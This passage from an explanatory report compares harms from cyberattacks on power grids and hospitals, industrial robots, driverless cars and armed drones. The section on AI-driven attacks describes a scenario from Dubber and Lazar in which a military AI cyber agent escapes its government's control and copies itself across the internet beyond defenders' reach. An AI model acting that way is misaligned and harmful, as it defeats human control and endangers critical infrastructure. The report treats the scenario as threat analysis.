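| 2003, actual | about 60 million | $4 billion to $10 billion | $70 to $170 |
| Van der Merwe | 700 million | $100 billion | $140 |
| Lloyd's standard version, direct losses | 350 million | $61 billion | $170 |
| Lloyd's standard version, five-year GDP loss | 350 million | $243 billion | $690 |
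| Lloyd's extreme version, direct losses | 1.3 billion | $223 billion | $170 |
| Lloyd's extreme version, five-year GDP loss | 1.3 billion | $1,024 billion | $800 |

(The dollars are from different years, so small differences mean little. The 2003 row uses 29 hours for everyone. Knake gives four days, which was probably the wait in the last areas to recover.)

The direct losses in Lloyd's scenario are close to van der Merwe's rate and to what happened in 2003. The much larger headline figures come from an economic model of the following five years. The model assumes that exports from the affected area stop during the outage and that consumption and labour productivity there fall by half. It also assumes that economic confidence falls by 5% in the standard version and 20% in the extreme one. In the model, some companies move away, and output returns to its earlier path only in the third year.

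Johansmeyer objects that in Lloyd's scenario, fewer than twice as many people lose power as in the 2003 blackout, but the economic damage is more than 24 times as great. This comparison leaves out how long the power is off. Lloyd's scenario has about six times as many person-days without power as the 2003 blackout, and its direct losses are about six times the high estimate for 2003. The objection is much stronger against Lloyd's five-year figure, because no real blackout has had a lasting effect on an economy as large as the one in the scenario.

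Lloyd's also did not calculate how likely the attack was. It only judged the attack improbable but within the 1-in-200 level of risk that insurers must be able to survive. Lee, Moskowitz and Pinelis (2018), in *Quantifying Improbability*, tested this judgement with a simulation of the region's power plants. They treated the success of each break-in as partly a matter of luck, and favoured the attackers by ignoring the chance of detection. Success was still improbable under Lloyd's assumptions, but it became considerably more likely when they gave the attackers slightly more skill or removed some arbitrary restrictions. Modest improvements in defence could almost rule it out. Because the result is so sensitive to these assumptions, an exact probability would be hard to believe.

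Repair times are another major uncertainty. In Lloyd's scenario, the damaged generators are out of service for an average of 3.5 to 5.5 months, but most customers get power back much sooner from undamaged plants. Large transformers would be harder to do without, and *Superintelligence Strategy* says they can take years to replace. If an attack destroyed many of them, the outage could last far longer than in either scenario.

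### How many people a blackout could kill

Lloyd's expects extra deaths from road accidents, heat, and failing hospital generators, and expects 10,000 people to need treatment because of contaminated water. It gives no death toll, but we can make a rough estimate from past blackouts.

The epidemiologists Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated that the 2003 blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City. The city had about 8 million people, so 29 hours without power comes to nearly 10 million person-days. At the same rate, a blackout of 700 million person-days would kill about 6,500 people. At $14.2 million per death, that loss of life would be valued at about $92 billion, nearly as much as the economic loss.

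Data from Hurricane Ida suggest a lower figure. The storm left more than a million households in Louisiana without power for over a week in summer 2021, and more than 80 people died. If each household had 2.5 people, the death rate was at most 4.6 per million person-days, which would mean about 3,200 deaths in van der Merwe's scenario. The rate from the blackout alone was lower still, because the storm itself killed some of these people.

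These calculations assume that each day without power is equally deadly. The first day may be worse because people are unprepared, or later days may be worse because hospitals run out of fuel and water. The season also matters. Still, it seems plausible that a week-long blackout affecting 100 million people would kill thousands, which would make a cyberattack that caused one far deadlier than any on record.

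Social breakdown could add to the toll, but the evidence for it is weak. Johansmeyer found no major unrest after the 2003 blackout or Hurricane Ida, even though Louisiana had recently been through another large hurricane and the COVID-19 pandemic. New York's 1977 blackout appears to be an exception, as it led to rioting that may have caused 80% of the economic damage.

### Patients in hacked hospitals

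The best evidence that cyberattacks have killed people comes from hospitals. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) matched a database of ransomware attacks on American hospitals from 2016 to 2021 with records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mostly covers people over 65. It compared changes at the attacked hospitals with changes at hospitals that were not attacked.

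In the first week of an attack, hospitals treated roughly a fifth fewer patients, and patient numbers took about three weeks to recover. Patients admitted during an attack are hard to compare with those admitted at other times, because ambulances may take the most urgent cases elsewhere. McGlave and colleagues therefore looked at people who were already in hospital when the attack began. About 4 in 100 of these patients died in hospital, compared with about 3 in 100 normally. The researchers estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the period studied.

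The likely causes are that doctors lose access to test results and records of allergies and medications, and that staff who have always used computers have to work on paper.

The estimate rests on few deaths, so chance could have made it too high or too low. It also assumes that, without the attacks, death rates at the attacked hospitals would have followed those at the other hospitals. But the count leaves out most younger patients, older people with private Medicare plans, and anyone who died because an ambulance had to travel further, so the true American total could be several times higher. Even 67 deaths would be valued at about $950 million using the official figure, well below NotPetya's estimated cost of $10 billion.

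Officials have confirmed far fewer deaths. In June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. In Germany, a woman died in 2020 after ransomware at a Düsseldorf hospital forced her ambulance to go to another city. Prosecutors could not prove that the delay had killed her.

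This gap is to be expected if the statistical estimate is right. An extra death per 100 patients can show up in data from many hospitals, but an investigator can rarely establish that one seriously ill patient would have lived without the attack. The cause of death is much clearer when a robot crushes someone. Official records therefore probably understate deaths from cyberattacks more than deaths from machines.

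### Rid on why cyberattacks are rarely violent

The political scientist Thomas Rid offered an influential explanation for the low death toll in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2011). He uses the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's definition of war, under which an act of war must be potentially lethal, be a means of forcing an enemy to do something, and have a political purpose. Rid argues that no known cyberattack met all three conditions, and that politically motivated attacks were instead new forms of sabotage, espionage or subversion (attempts to weaken trust in an authority).

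Rid points out that a bomb carries its own explosive, whereas malware has to use energy already present in its target, such as the motion of a centrifuge or car, or the heat of molten steel. Without a suitable target, code cannot injure anyone. Rid also thinks that cyberattacks can reduce violence, because they let a government sabotage something it might otherwise have bombed. Stuxnet, for example, sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz, where an air strike would probably have killed people.

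An act of digital sabotage that released toxic gas over a city would be a disaster whether or not it counted as war. Attackers also gain more targets as companies connect more cars, factories and medical devices to networks.

The record fits Rid's theory, but partly because of restraint and luck. The Khuzestan attackers apparently waited for the workers to leave, and the people behind Triton made a mistake. Neither case shows that lethal attacks are technically impossible.

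### Maschmeyer's trilemma

*The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) explains why cyberattacks also disappoint the governments that launch them. Attackers want speed, intensity (how much damage they do) and control over the effects, but improving one tends to worsen the other two.

Hackers depend on secretly exploiting someone else's system, and learning how it works takes time. Hurrying makes discovery or failure more likely, and a more damaging attack has more ways to go wrong. Maschmeyer tested this theory on the conflict between Russia and Ukraine and found that cyber operations had been of limited use. The attacks on Ukraine's power grid took a long time to prepare and caused short outages. NotPetya did far more damage, but its developers lost control of it.

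Critics doubt that the limits are so strict. Healey (2022) argued that Maschmeyer's assessment ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that secret exploitation always involves the trade-off, so cyber operations become less attractive as a government's goals become more important and urgent. An article in War on the Rocks accepts the trade-off but attributes much of the delay to organisation. It argues that US Cyber Command inherited an intelligence agency's habits of patience, and so takes weeks or months over operations that could take hours.

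The trilemma helps explain why digital attacks disappoint militaries, but it is less useful for ruling out disasters. A general has little use for a weapon that might spread to friendly countries, but a terrorist or an AI that wants as much damage as possible may not care. Giving up control would leave such an attacker freer to pursue speed and intensity. Maschmeyer's theory therefore suggests that governments will seldom choose the worst attacks, but it is less reassuring about attackers who want only destruction.

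### Whether AI-driven attacks could outpace repair

Bahrami and colleagues argue that the trilemma reflects the limits of human hackers and that AI is weakening it. An AI system could watch thousands of targets, notice when an update closes one way in, and find another. It could also keep attacking while the victim recovers. They propose comparing how fast attackers do damage with how fast victims recover, because repairable damage may become permanent in practice if new damage arrives faster than people can repair it.

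Suppose a country's engineers can restore 10 control systems a week. If attackers disable 5 a week, the engineers keep up and only a few systems are down at any time. If attackers disable 15, the backlog grows by 5 a week and reaches 50 after ten weeks, even though all 50 can be repaired. Harm rises suddenly once attacks exceed the engineers' capacity, so a long record of quick recoveries would give little warning.

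The argument is convincing about speed, given how quickly Claude Mythos can write exploits, but less convincing about physical damage. A hacker can test an exploit thousands of times on a copy of Windows, but usually has no copy of a particular refinery to practise on, and a failed attempt may alert the refinery's operators.

The example also assumes that attackers can keep hitting repaired systems. Engineers will usually close the hole that the attackers used, and they can disconnect equipment until it is safe. Hackers disabled about 80% of Iran's petrol stations in October 2021 and about 70% in December 2023. The second attack shows that a victim can fail to fix its weaknesses in two years, but it is a long way from continuous attacks that prevent recovery. Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that there is no complete public example of an AI-enabled strategic campaign. They also expect AI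 to help attackers more than defenders for now. (Both lead authors work for companies in the AI security business.)

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) describes a worse possibility, in which a government builds an autonomous AI agent to attack infrastructure, loses control of it, and the agent copies itself across the internet. Defenders would have to find every copy, and might never know whether they had. Dubber and Lazar think this makes such an agent more dangerous than a single rogue physical weapon, which they liken to an industrial accident and which eventually runs out of fuel, ammunition or spare parts.

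Their comparison is fair for a single machine, but a self-copying agent also has supply problems, because a capable AI model needs powerful computers and runs slowly when split across many weaker ones. Dubber and Lazar regard this as an engineering problem that well-funded states could solve within a few years. They also concede that AI systems at the time were weakest at planning and carrying out the final stage of an attack without human help.

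Manual control could limit the damage even if defenders never found every copy of the malware. Malware cannot get past human operators on its own, and they help to restore service after an attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that replacing them with AI could remove both protections. Ukraine was able to return to manual operation in 2015, but Knake reports that most experts expect this to be difficult for the more complex American grid, and some newer equipment may have no manual controls. He recommends that utilities keep the ability to operate manually and practise it every year.

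## Accidents with industrial robots, driverless cars and humanoids

Civilian robots sometimes kill people accidentally, usually one at a time and in factories. The record of these deaths is clearer than the record of deaths linked to cyberattacks on hospitals, although it still has gaps.

### Deaths in American workplaces

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) uses the US government's census of fatal work injuries, which draws on death certificates, news reports and official investigations. The census had no separate code for robots, so Layne searched its written descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", and read every match to check that a robot had played a part.

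The search found 41 deaths in 26 years, or about 1.6 a year. In 32 of the deaths, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the worker. Thirty-four of the robots were fixed in place, and 32 of the deaths happened in manufacturing. At least 24 happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In one case, a driverless forklift restarted and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it. In 1984, federal investigators looked into the death of a worker who had entered a robot's enclosure without switching off the power.

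Layne thinks the true number is probably higher, because the search missed any description that used a different word, such as "manipulator", or didn't mention the robot at all.

Deaths rose only from 19 in the first 13 years to 22 in the next 13, while the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. The American death rate per robot therefore probably fell. The fall may have been larger than these figures show, because the census allowed longer descriptions from 2011, which made robot deaths easier to find.

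### Injuries

The largest set of injury data comes from Ohio, a centre of American car manufacturing. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 1,076 robot-related claims in the state's insurance records for work injuries. About 85% were "medical-only" claims, which involve at most seven days off work. Cuts and bruises were the most common injuries, and the median claim cost $532.

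Six people were hurt so badly that they could never work again, and their claims account for almost half of the $8.3 million total. Only one claim was for a death. Layne counted six robot-related deaths in Ohio over a slightly longer period that began earlier, so the claims may not include some of the worst accidents, possibly because large employers can insure themselves instead of using the state system.

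"Robot-related" is also a broad label. About a fifth of the claims were for overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, and at least 19% involved a robot that had no power at the time.

Yearly claims fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020. Suresh and colleagues suggest that newer safety standards and better technology helped. That is plausible, but claims can also fall when factories employ fewer people.

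Other records show a similar pattern of frequent small accidents and occasional serious ones. Suresh and colleagues cite 77 robot-related incidents in federal reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, which identified these incidents, recommends measures to prevent finger amputations and sensors that can detect a single hand or arm. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. The country has about seven times the world average number of robots per factory worker, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026).

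### Deaths per robot

Factories worldwide had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The count covers programmable machines with at least three axes of movement, so it leaves out driverless cars and drones.

Layne's deaths are American and this count is global, but a rough estimate is still possible. Suppose the United States had an average of 150,000 industrial robots over Layne's 26 years. Then:

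1.6 deaths a year ÷ 150,000 robots = about 1 death per 100,000 robots a year

5 million robots × 1 per 100,000 = about 50 deaths a year worldwide

If the true American average was half as large, the estimate would double to about 100. The 50-death estimate would also be too low if Layne missed many deaths or if other countries have weaker safety rules, and too high if robots have become safer since 2017. The toll is probably in the tens or low hundreds. Fifty deaths at $14.2 million each come to about $700 million, less than half the lower estimate of what the CrowdStrike outage cost.

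### Driverless cars

Driverless cars share the road with people, without the cages that protect workers from factory robots. The best data come from Waymo, the American robotaxi company, which compares its own cars with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The table converts its published results into approximate numbers of crashes.

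| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 1,020 | 180 | 82% |
| Anyone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 440 | 80 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |

The numbers include crashes that other drivers caused. Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes were rear-end collisions, the type in which Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smallest.

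Waymo has an interest in the result, but there are good reasons to believe that the reduction is real. The analysis uses crash reports that Waymo must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, and anyone can download the data. Waymo's researchers have published their method in peer-reviewed journals. They raise the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. This adjustment is debatable, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%.

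An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller advantage. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, Waymo's rate was higher than human drivers'. Waymo's newer data show 84% fewer injury crashes there, but the two studies cover different years and kinds of crash.

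Waymo says its cars have not driven far enough for it to compare deaths separately. The United States has slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles driven, so only about three deaths would be expected if humans had driven the same distance as Waymo's cars. The comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

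The data are even weaker evidence about a rare failure of the whole fleet. Millions of miles are good evidence about ordinary crashes, because each mile is another chance to have one. But for a failure caused by a bad software update, which could affect hundreds of cars at once, the number of updates matters more than the number of miles. Suppose a company has released 50 major updates without a disaster. The chance of disaster per update could still be as high as 6%, because at that risk a company would get through 50 updates without a disaster about 5% of the time (0.94^50).

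### Driver-assistance systems

Systems such as Tesla's Autopilot can steer and brake, but they require a person to watch the road and take over when necessary. Their crashes belong in a separate category because they often involve a driver who trusted the system too much.

NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. These numbers do not give a crash rate, and Autopilot did not necessarily cause all 956 crashes. But they suggest that partial automation can be dangerous even if full automation turns out to be safer than human driving.

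### Why most accidents stay small

A typical factory robot is bolted to the floor, and its arm can reach only a few metres. A fence or light sensor usually keeps people away while it runs. If someone gets past this barrier and the arm hits them, it may kill them, but the robot can't move to reach other people in the building. In each of the accidents that Layne describes individually, one person died.

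Stopping a robot ends the danger, but someone has to notice the accident first. In the first known robot death in the United States, in 1979, the arm kept working after it struck a man, and nobody found him for 30 minutes.

Many newer robots work beside people without a fence, and their makers limit the force of a collision instead. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes German experiments with a lightweight arm holding tools such as a screwdriver and a knife. When researchers turned off collision detection, the tools went deep into soft tissue. Even a weak robot can therefore cause a serious wound if it holds a sharp tool, but only to someone within reach.

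A moving driverless car has much more energy than a lightweight robot arm and can travel anywhere its software allows. But most crashes involve only a few vehicles, and a crash in one city does not cause crashes in others.

### Waymo's freeway suspension

A shared fault can remove this protection, because all the cars in a fleet may run the same software. Waymo had such a problem in autumn 2026.

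On 5 November, three Waymo driverless cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the state then barred the cars from its freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the company's second freeway halt of the year.

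On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls over faults in its automated driving system, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, the entire fleet, while The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives 3,871. Waymo had reportedly already sent out an update for the police-signal fault but was still working on a fix for the closed-lane fault.

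Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The harm stayed small partly because the fault mattered only when a car reached a closed lane. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Because they were spread over about five weeks, the regulator had time to step in. CrowdStrike's faulty update, by contrast, crashed millions of computers before most owners could react.

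A fault in a driverless fleet could spread just as quickly if an update made the cars dangerous on any road. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1% of Waymo's 4,488 cars each killed one person before the company could stop them. About 45 people would die, more than in all the workplace accidents that Layne found. In a fleet of a million cars, the same failure would kill 10,000. Companies can reduce this risk by testing each update on a few cars first and by designing cars to stop safely when something goes wrong. The probability is unknown, but the potential severity grows with the number of cars that depend on the same software. (An attacker who controlled a fleet could also choose the worst moment.)

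A software update sent to every car may not fix the fault. In 2025, Waymo recalled cars that had driven past stopped school buses, and said its fix had reached the fleet by 17 November. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

### Humanoids

There appears to be no official count of people injured by humanoids. Layne's data end in 2017 and the Ohio data in 2020, before companies sold humanoids in large numbers, so neither could show much about them.

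The best-known safety complaint about humanoids is a lawsuit filed in November 2025 by Robert Gruendel, a former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI. He claimed that the company's humanoids were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that a malfunctioning one had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure rejected the allegations. If they are true, they show that a humanoid can apply dangerous force, but not how often humanoids injure people.

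So far, too few humanoids have been in use for the lack of recorded deaths to show that they are safe. Manufacturers shipped at most about 18,000 in 2025. At the rough industrial rate of 1 death per 100,000 robots a year, that many would kill one person about every five years. Humanoids could therefore be several times as deadly as factory arms and still have no recorded deaths.

Humanoids might well be more dangerous per machine than bolted-down robot arms, because they can move around and are meant to work near people. Switching off the power usually makes a bolted-down arm safe, but it may make a two-legged robot fall on whoever is next to it. But many humanoids are now in laboratories or at shows, where trained staff can keep people away.

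### The harm that robots prevent

Counting only accidents overstates the harm robots do, because they often replace dangerous human work. If Waymo's comparison is right, its cars avoided about 840 injury crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance, including 55 that would have killed or seriously injured someone.

The evidence from factories is less direct. Dinerstein's *Robots, and Our Physical and Mental Health* summarises research from Germany that linked greater exposure to robots with a 5% lower risk of reporting a disability and a 4% reduction in very physically demanding work, but found no significant effect on workers' mental burden. Suresh and colleagues cite the same results and report that automation in small manufacturing firms usually reduced harmful strain on muscles and joints. In developing countries, however, research suggests that injuries rose in the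 first years of robot use and fell later as safety rules took effect.

These benefits could easily outweigh the accidents. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars prevents 100 deaths a year but has a 1% annual chance of a shared software fault that kills 1,000 people. The fault adds an average of 10 deaths a year, so the fleet still saves 90 lives a year on average. But the fleet could also cause a single disaster that the same number of human drivers would be very unlikely to cause, because no software fault could affect them all at once.

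## Armed drones and autonomous weapons

Armed drones are designed to kill, whereas factory robots and driverless cars rarely kill anyone because their makers try hard to prevent it. In Russia's war in Ukraine, drones cause most of the casualties on both sides. They have killed far more people than any other kind of machine that fits a broad definition of "robot", although human pilots still fly most of them.

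### Casualties in Ukraine

Ukrainian drones killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026, according to the Ukrainian Defence Ministry. Rushton (2026) reports in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* that drones accounted for 32,739 of Russia's 46,230 casualties in September, or about 70%. Monthly casualties from drones have been fairly steady, ranging from about 26,200 in February to 34,000 in March (h.ua, 2026, *Українські дрони задепонували або поранили 302 тисячі російських військових*).

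The drone count comes from video. Units record each hit in Delta, the Ukrainian army's battlefield software, and Brave1, a government technology body, verifies it. That is better evidence than most wartime claims, but Brave1 belongs to one side of the war. Units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for more drones and other equipment, so they have a reason to count doubtful hits. A video may not show whether a soldier survived, and two drones may hit the same person. The total for all weapons comes from Ukraine's General Staff, so the 70% share depends on two Ukrainian counts.

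A similar estimate from outside the Ukrainian government measures equipment losses instead. In early 2025, Watling and Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence think tank, attributed 60 to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to small drones. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, quotes a higher figure from Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister. But Fedorov was counting strikes, many of which hurt nobody, while one large bomb can hurt many people.

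It is harder to say how many of the 302,000 died. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded* cites President Zelensky as saying, based on intelligence, that 62% of Russian casualties are deaths. At that rate, drones killed about 187,000 Russians in ten months. If only a quarter died, a share closer to that of many earlier wars, drones killed about 75,000. Neither figure includes the Ukrainians killed by Russian drones.

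Some of these soldiers would have died even without drones, because both armies would have fired more artillery.

### Production and cost

Most of these weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through a camera and usually crashes into the target. Ukraine's Defence Ministry said it bought more than 1.5 million of them in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. Vladimir Putin said Russia made more than 1.5 million drones of all types in 2024. No outsider has audited these official claims, and the Ukrainian figures are for actual and planned purchases, not factory output. For 2026, h.ua reports that Ukraine's procurement agency contracted for 300% more drones than in the previous year, which would be four times as many, but it gives no total.

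A simple FPV drone costs roughly $500, the price soldiers and manufacturers usually quote to journalists. Versions with thermal cameras or AI guidance cost more. At $500 each, about 50 FPV drones cost as much as the average humanoid robot did in 2025.

These figures allow a very rough estimate of how many drones it takes to cause one casualty. Suppose Ukraine used them in 2026 at a rate of 4.5 million a year. Then from 1 January to 25 October:

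4.5 million × 298 ÷ 365 = about 3.7 million drones

3.7 million ÷ 302,000 = about 12 drones per casualty

12 × $500 = about $6,000 per casualty

If Ukraine instead used four times as many, the result is about 49 drones and $24,000 per casualty. Both estimates are probably too high for attacks on people, since many drones attack vehicles and buildings.

### Degrees of autonomy

People often call all armed drones "killer robots", but they differ in how much they do without a person.

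| Type of drone | Who picks the target | Who steers the final approach | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted | A person | A person | Probably the most common |
| Self-guiding in the final approach | A person | Software | Growing quickly |
| Fully autonomous | Software | Software | A few reported cases |

With final-approach guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and software then follows it and steers the drone into it without needing the radio link. This guidance exists mainly because the last few hundred metres are the hardest part of an attack. The drone flies low, the pilot may lose the video feed, and radio jamming is often strongest near the target.

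Brave1 tested autonomous attack systems from seven manufacturers in 2026. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving ground target from more than 500 metres away and complete the attack without further help. První zprávy's *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (2026) reports that six of the seven passed, and that the operator still decides whether to activate the autonomous mode.

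Brave1 also said that successful hits using AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. Without a starting number, it's hard to know how important AI guidance has become. A rise from 0.5% of all hits to 5% would be tenfold, as would a rise from 5% to 50%.

Fully autonomous weapons are much rarer in this war. In September 2025, Perlo and colleagues wrote that fully autonomous military robots were not yet widely used in combat. That still seemed true in November 2026, when activists said armed drones able to strike independently had appeared only in select cases (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)).

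A Russian drone that killed three people may have chosen its own target. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computer module with unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreckage. This is good evidence that the drone could recognise targets, but weaker evidence that no person chose the target on that flight, because the same equipment can guide a drone to a target its operator has picked.

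By some definitions, autonomous weapons are old. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) points out that dozens of navies have used automatic guns against incoming missiles for years, and that a 2017 survey found 49 deployed weapon systems able to engage targets without an operator. But a soldier in a wood is much harder to distinguish from his surroundings than a missile approaching a ship, and may look much like a farmer. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* reports that AI helps drones navigate and recognise targets under jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

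### What the body contributes and what the AI contributes

So far, the casualties in Ukraine mainly show the danger of cheap flying hardware. A motor carries an explosive to a person, and a human pilot aims it through a camera and makes most of the decisions. If every AI guidance module in Ukraine stopped working, drones would probably still kill thousands of people a month. Many FPV drones would hardly count as robots under Calo's definition, because their pilots do the processing.

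AI can still make each drone more effective. Watling and Reynolds estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. If so, 20 to 40% reached them, and perfect guidance could multiply successful attacks by at most 2.5 to 5. The real gain would be smaller because some drones fail for reasons other than guidance, such as a flat battery.

AI also assisted a human operator in the 2020 assassination of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's leading nuclear scientist. The operator fired a machine gun from more than 1,000 miles away, and AI reportedly corrected for a delay of over a second and a half between the operator's commands and the gun's movements. A person chose the victim, but the shots would probably have missed without the AI.

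Autonomy may add more to the danger by reducing the number of people needed, which has little effect on a single attack but greatly affects how many attacks an army can carry out.

### How lethal capacity grows

The number of people drones can kill depends on both machines and operators:

hits per day = drones launched per day × share that hit

An army cannot launch more drones than it has, or more than its operators can direct. Suppose 2,000 pilots each fly five FPV drones a day, one after another. They would launch 10,000 a day, or 3.65 million a year, about four-fifths of the 4.5 million that Ukraine planned to buy in 2025. Building more drones without training more pilots would soon add very few launches.

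If better software let each pilot direct ten drones at once, the same 2,000 people could launch 100,000 a day, or 36.5 million a year. That is about eight times Ukraine's planned purchases, so the supply of drones, rather than the number of pilots, would limit launches. Autonomy therefore increases lethal capacity until pilots can launch every available drone, after which capacity grows only with production.

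Unlike a worm, a drone cannot copy itself. An FPV drone usually destroys itself in the attack, so someone has to build, transport and charge another for the next attack. The damage grows in proportion to production, not exponentially, but production can reach millions of drones, as it has in Ukraine.

Militaries are working on larger groups of drones. Maas and colleagues describe an American test in which 103 small drones coordinated with one another, and Israel's use of drone swarms in Gaza in May 2021 to find and strike targets. The US Navy has discussed how to deal with "super swarms" of up to a million drones, though nobody is known to have flown one.

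### Range, payload and defences

Most of the killing happens close to the front. Rushton reports that the "kill zone", where drones make movement extremely dangerous, now reaches 20 kilometres. Small battery-powered drones cannot fly much further. They typically carry only a few kilograms of explosive, enough to kill a few people or wreck a vehicle but not to destroy an apartment building. Larger drones can fly hundreds or thousands of kilometres with bigger warheads, but they cost tens of thousands of dollars or more and are easier to spot.

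Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Both armies have responded by flying drones on long fibre-optic cables, which cannot be jammed but can snag and limit the drone's movement. AI guidance removes the need for a link in the last part of the flight. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) discusses why jamming may become less effective as AI-guided drones spread, and whether dummy targets could fool them. A decoy may work better against software than against a person, who can notice that a tank is made of plywood.

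Defenders can also shoot drones down. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said in December 2026 that his forces were stopping 80% of Russia's fast jet-powered drones, but still called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). At that rate, 100 of every 500 drones get through. Raising the rate to 90% would halve that number, which would help as much as destroying half the factories that make the drones.

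Export controls could also slow drone production, because drone makers need motors, batteries, magnets and chips, many of which come from China.

### Drones and cyber operations in the same war

Russia has used both hacking and drones heavily against Ukraine, with very different results.

| | Drones | Cyber operations |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | At least tens of thousands in 2026 | None publicly confirmed |
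| Physical destruction | Vehicles, buildings and energy facilities | Mostly wiped computers and disabled equipment |
| Military effect | Most casualties; tanks rarely seen near the front | Spying and temporary disruption |

The most damaging cyber operations mainly affected communications and data. As the full-scale invasion began in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's military used. In December 2023, an attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, cut off about 24 million customers, some for days. Its parent company estimated the lost revenue at roughly $95 million, largely from compensating customers. The earlier attacks on the power grid, in 2015 and 2016, caused blackouts that lasted hours.

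Drones have changed how soldiers fight. A Ukrainian military spokesperson cited by Rushton says Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults because much cheaper drones quickly find and hit them. CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones* reports an estimate by Russian military bloggers that soldiers who reach certain parts of the front survive for an average of 20 to 35 minutes. The estimate is weak evidence because the bloggers have no obvious way to measure this, but as Russians they have little reason to exaggerate Ukraine's success.

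Cyber operations come closer to drones when harm is measured in money, but drones still do more harm. NotPetya cost about $10 billion worldwide. Even the lower estimate of 75,000 drone deaths in 2026 amounts to about $1.1 trillion at the American valuation of a life. That valuation may not suit soldiers in a war, but the deaths would outweigh NotPetya's cost at any value above about $133,000 each.

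The comparison may somewhat understate the harm from cyberattacks. Stolen messages or hacked cameras can reveal where soldiers are, and if a drone then kills them, they are counted only as drone deaths. Official records may also miss some deaths from cyberattacks. But these omissions would have to total tens of thousands of deaths to close the gap.

### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Some researchers and campaigners think that autonomous drones could eventually kill on the scale of a nuclear weapon. They argue that small drones are cheap enough to build in huge numbers, and that autonomy lets a few people launch all of them, so an attacker doesn't need a large army that might refuse. They add that drones need no enriched uranium or other tightly controlled material, so more governments, and perhaps terrorists, could obtain them.

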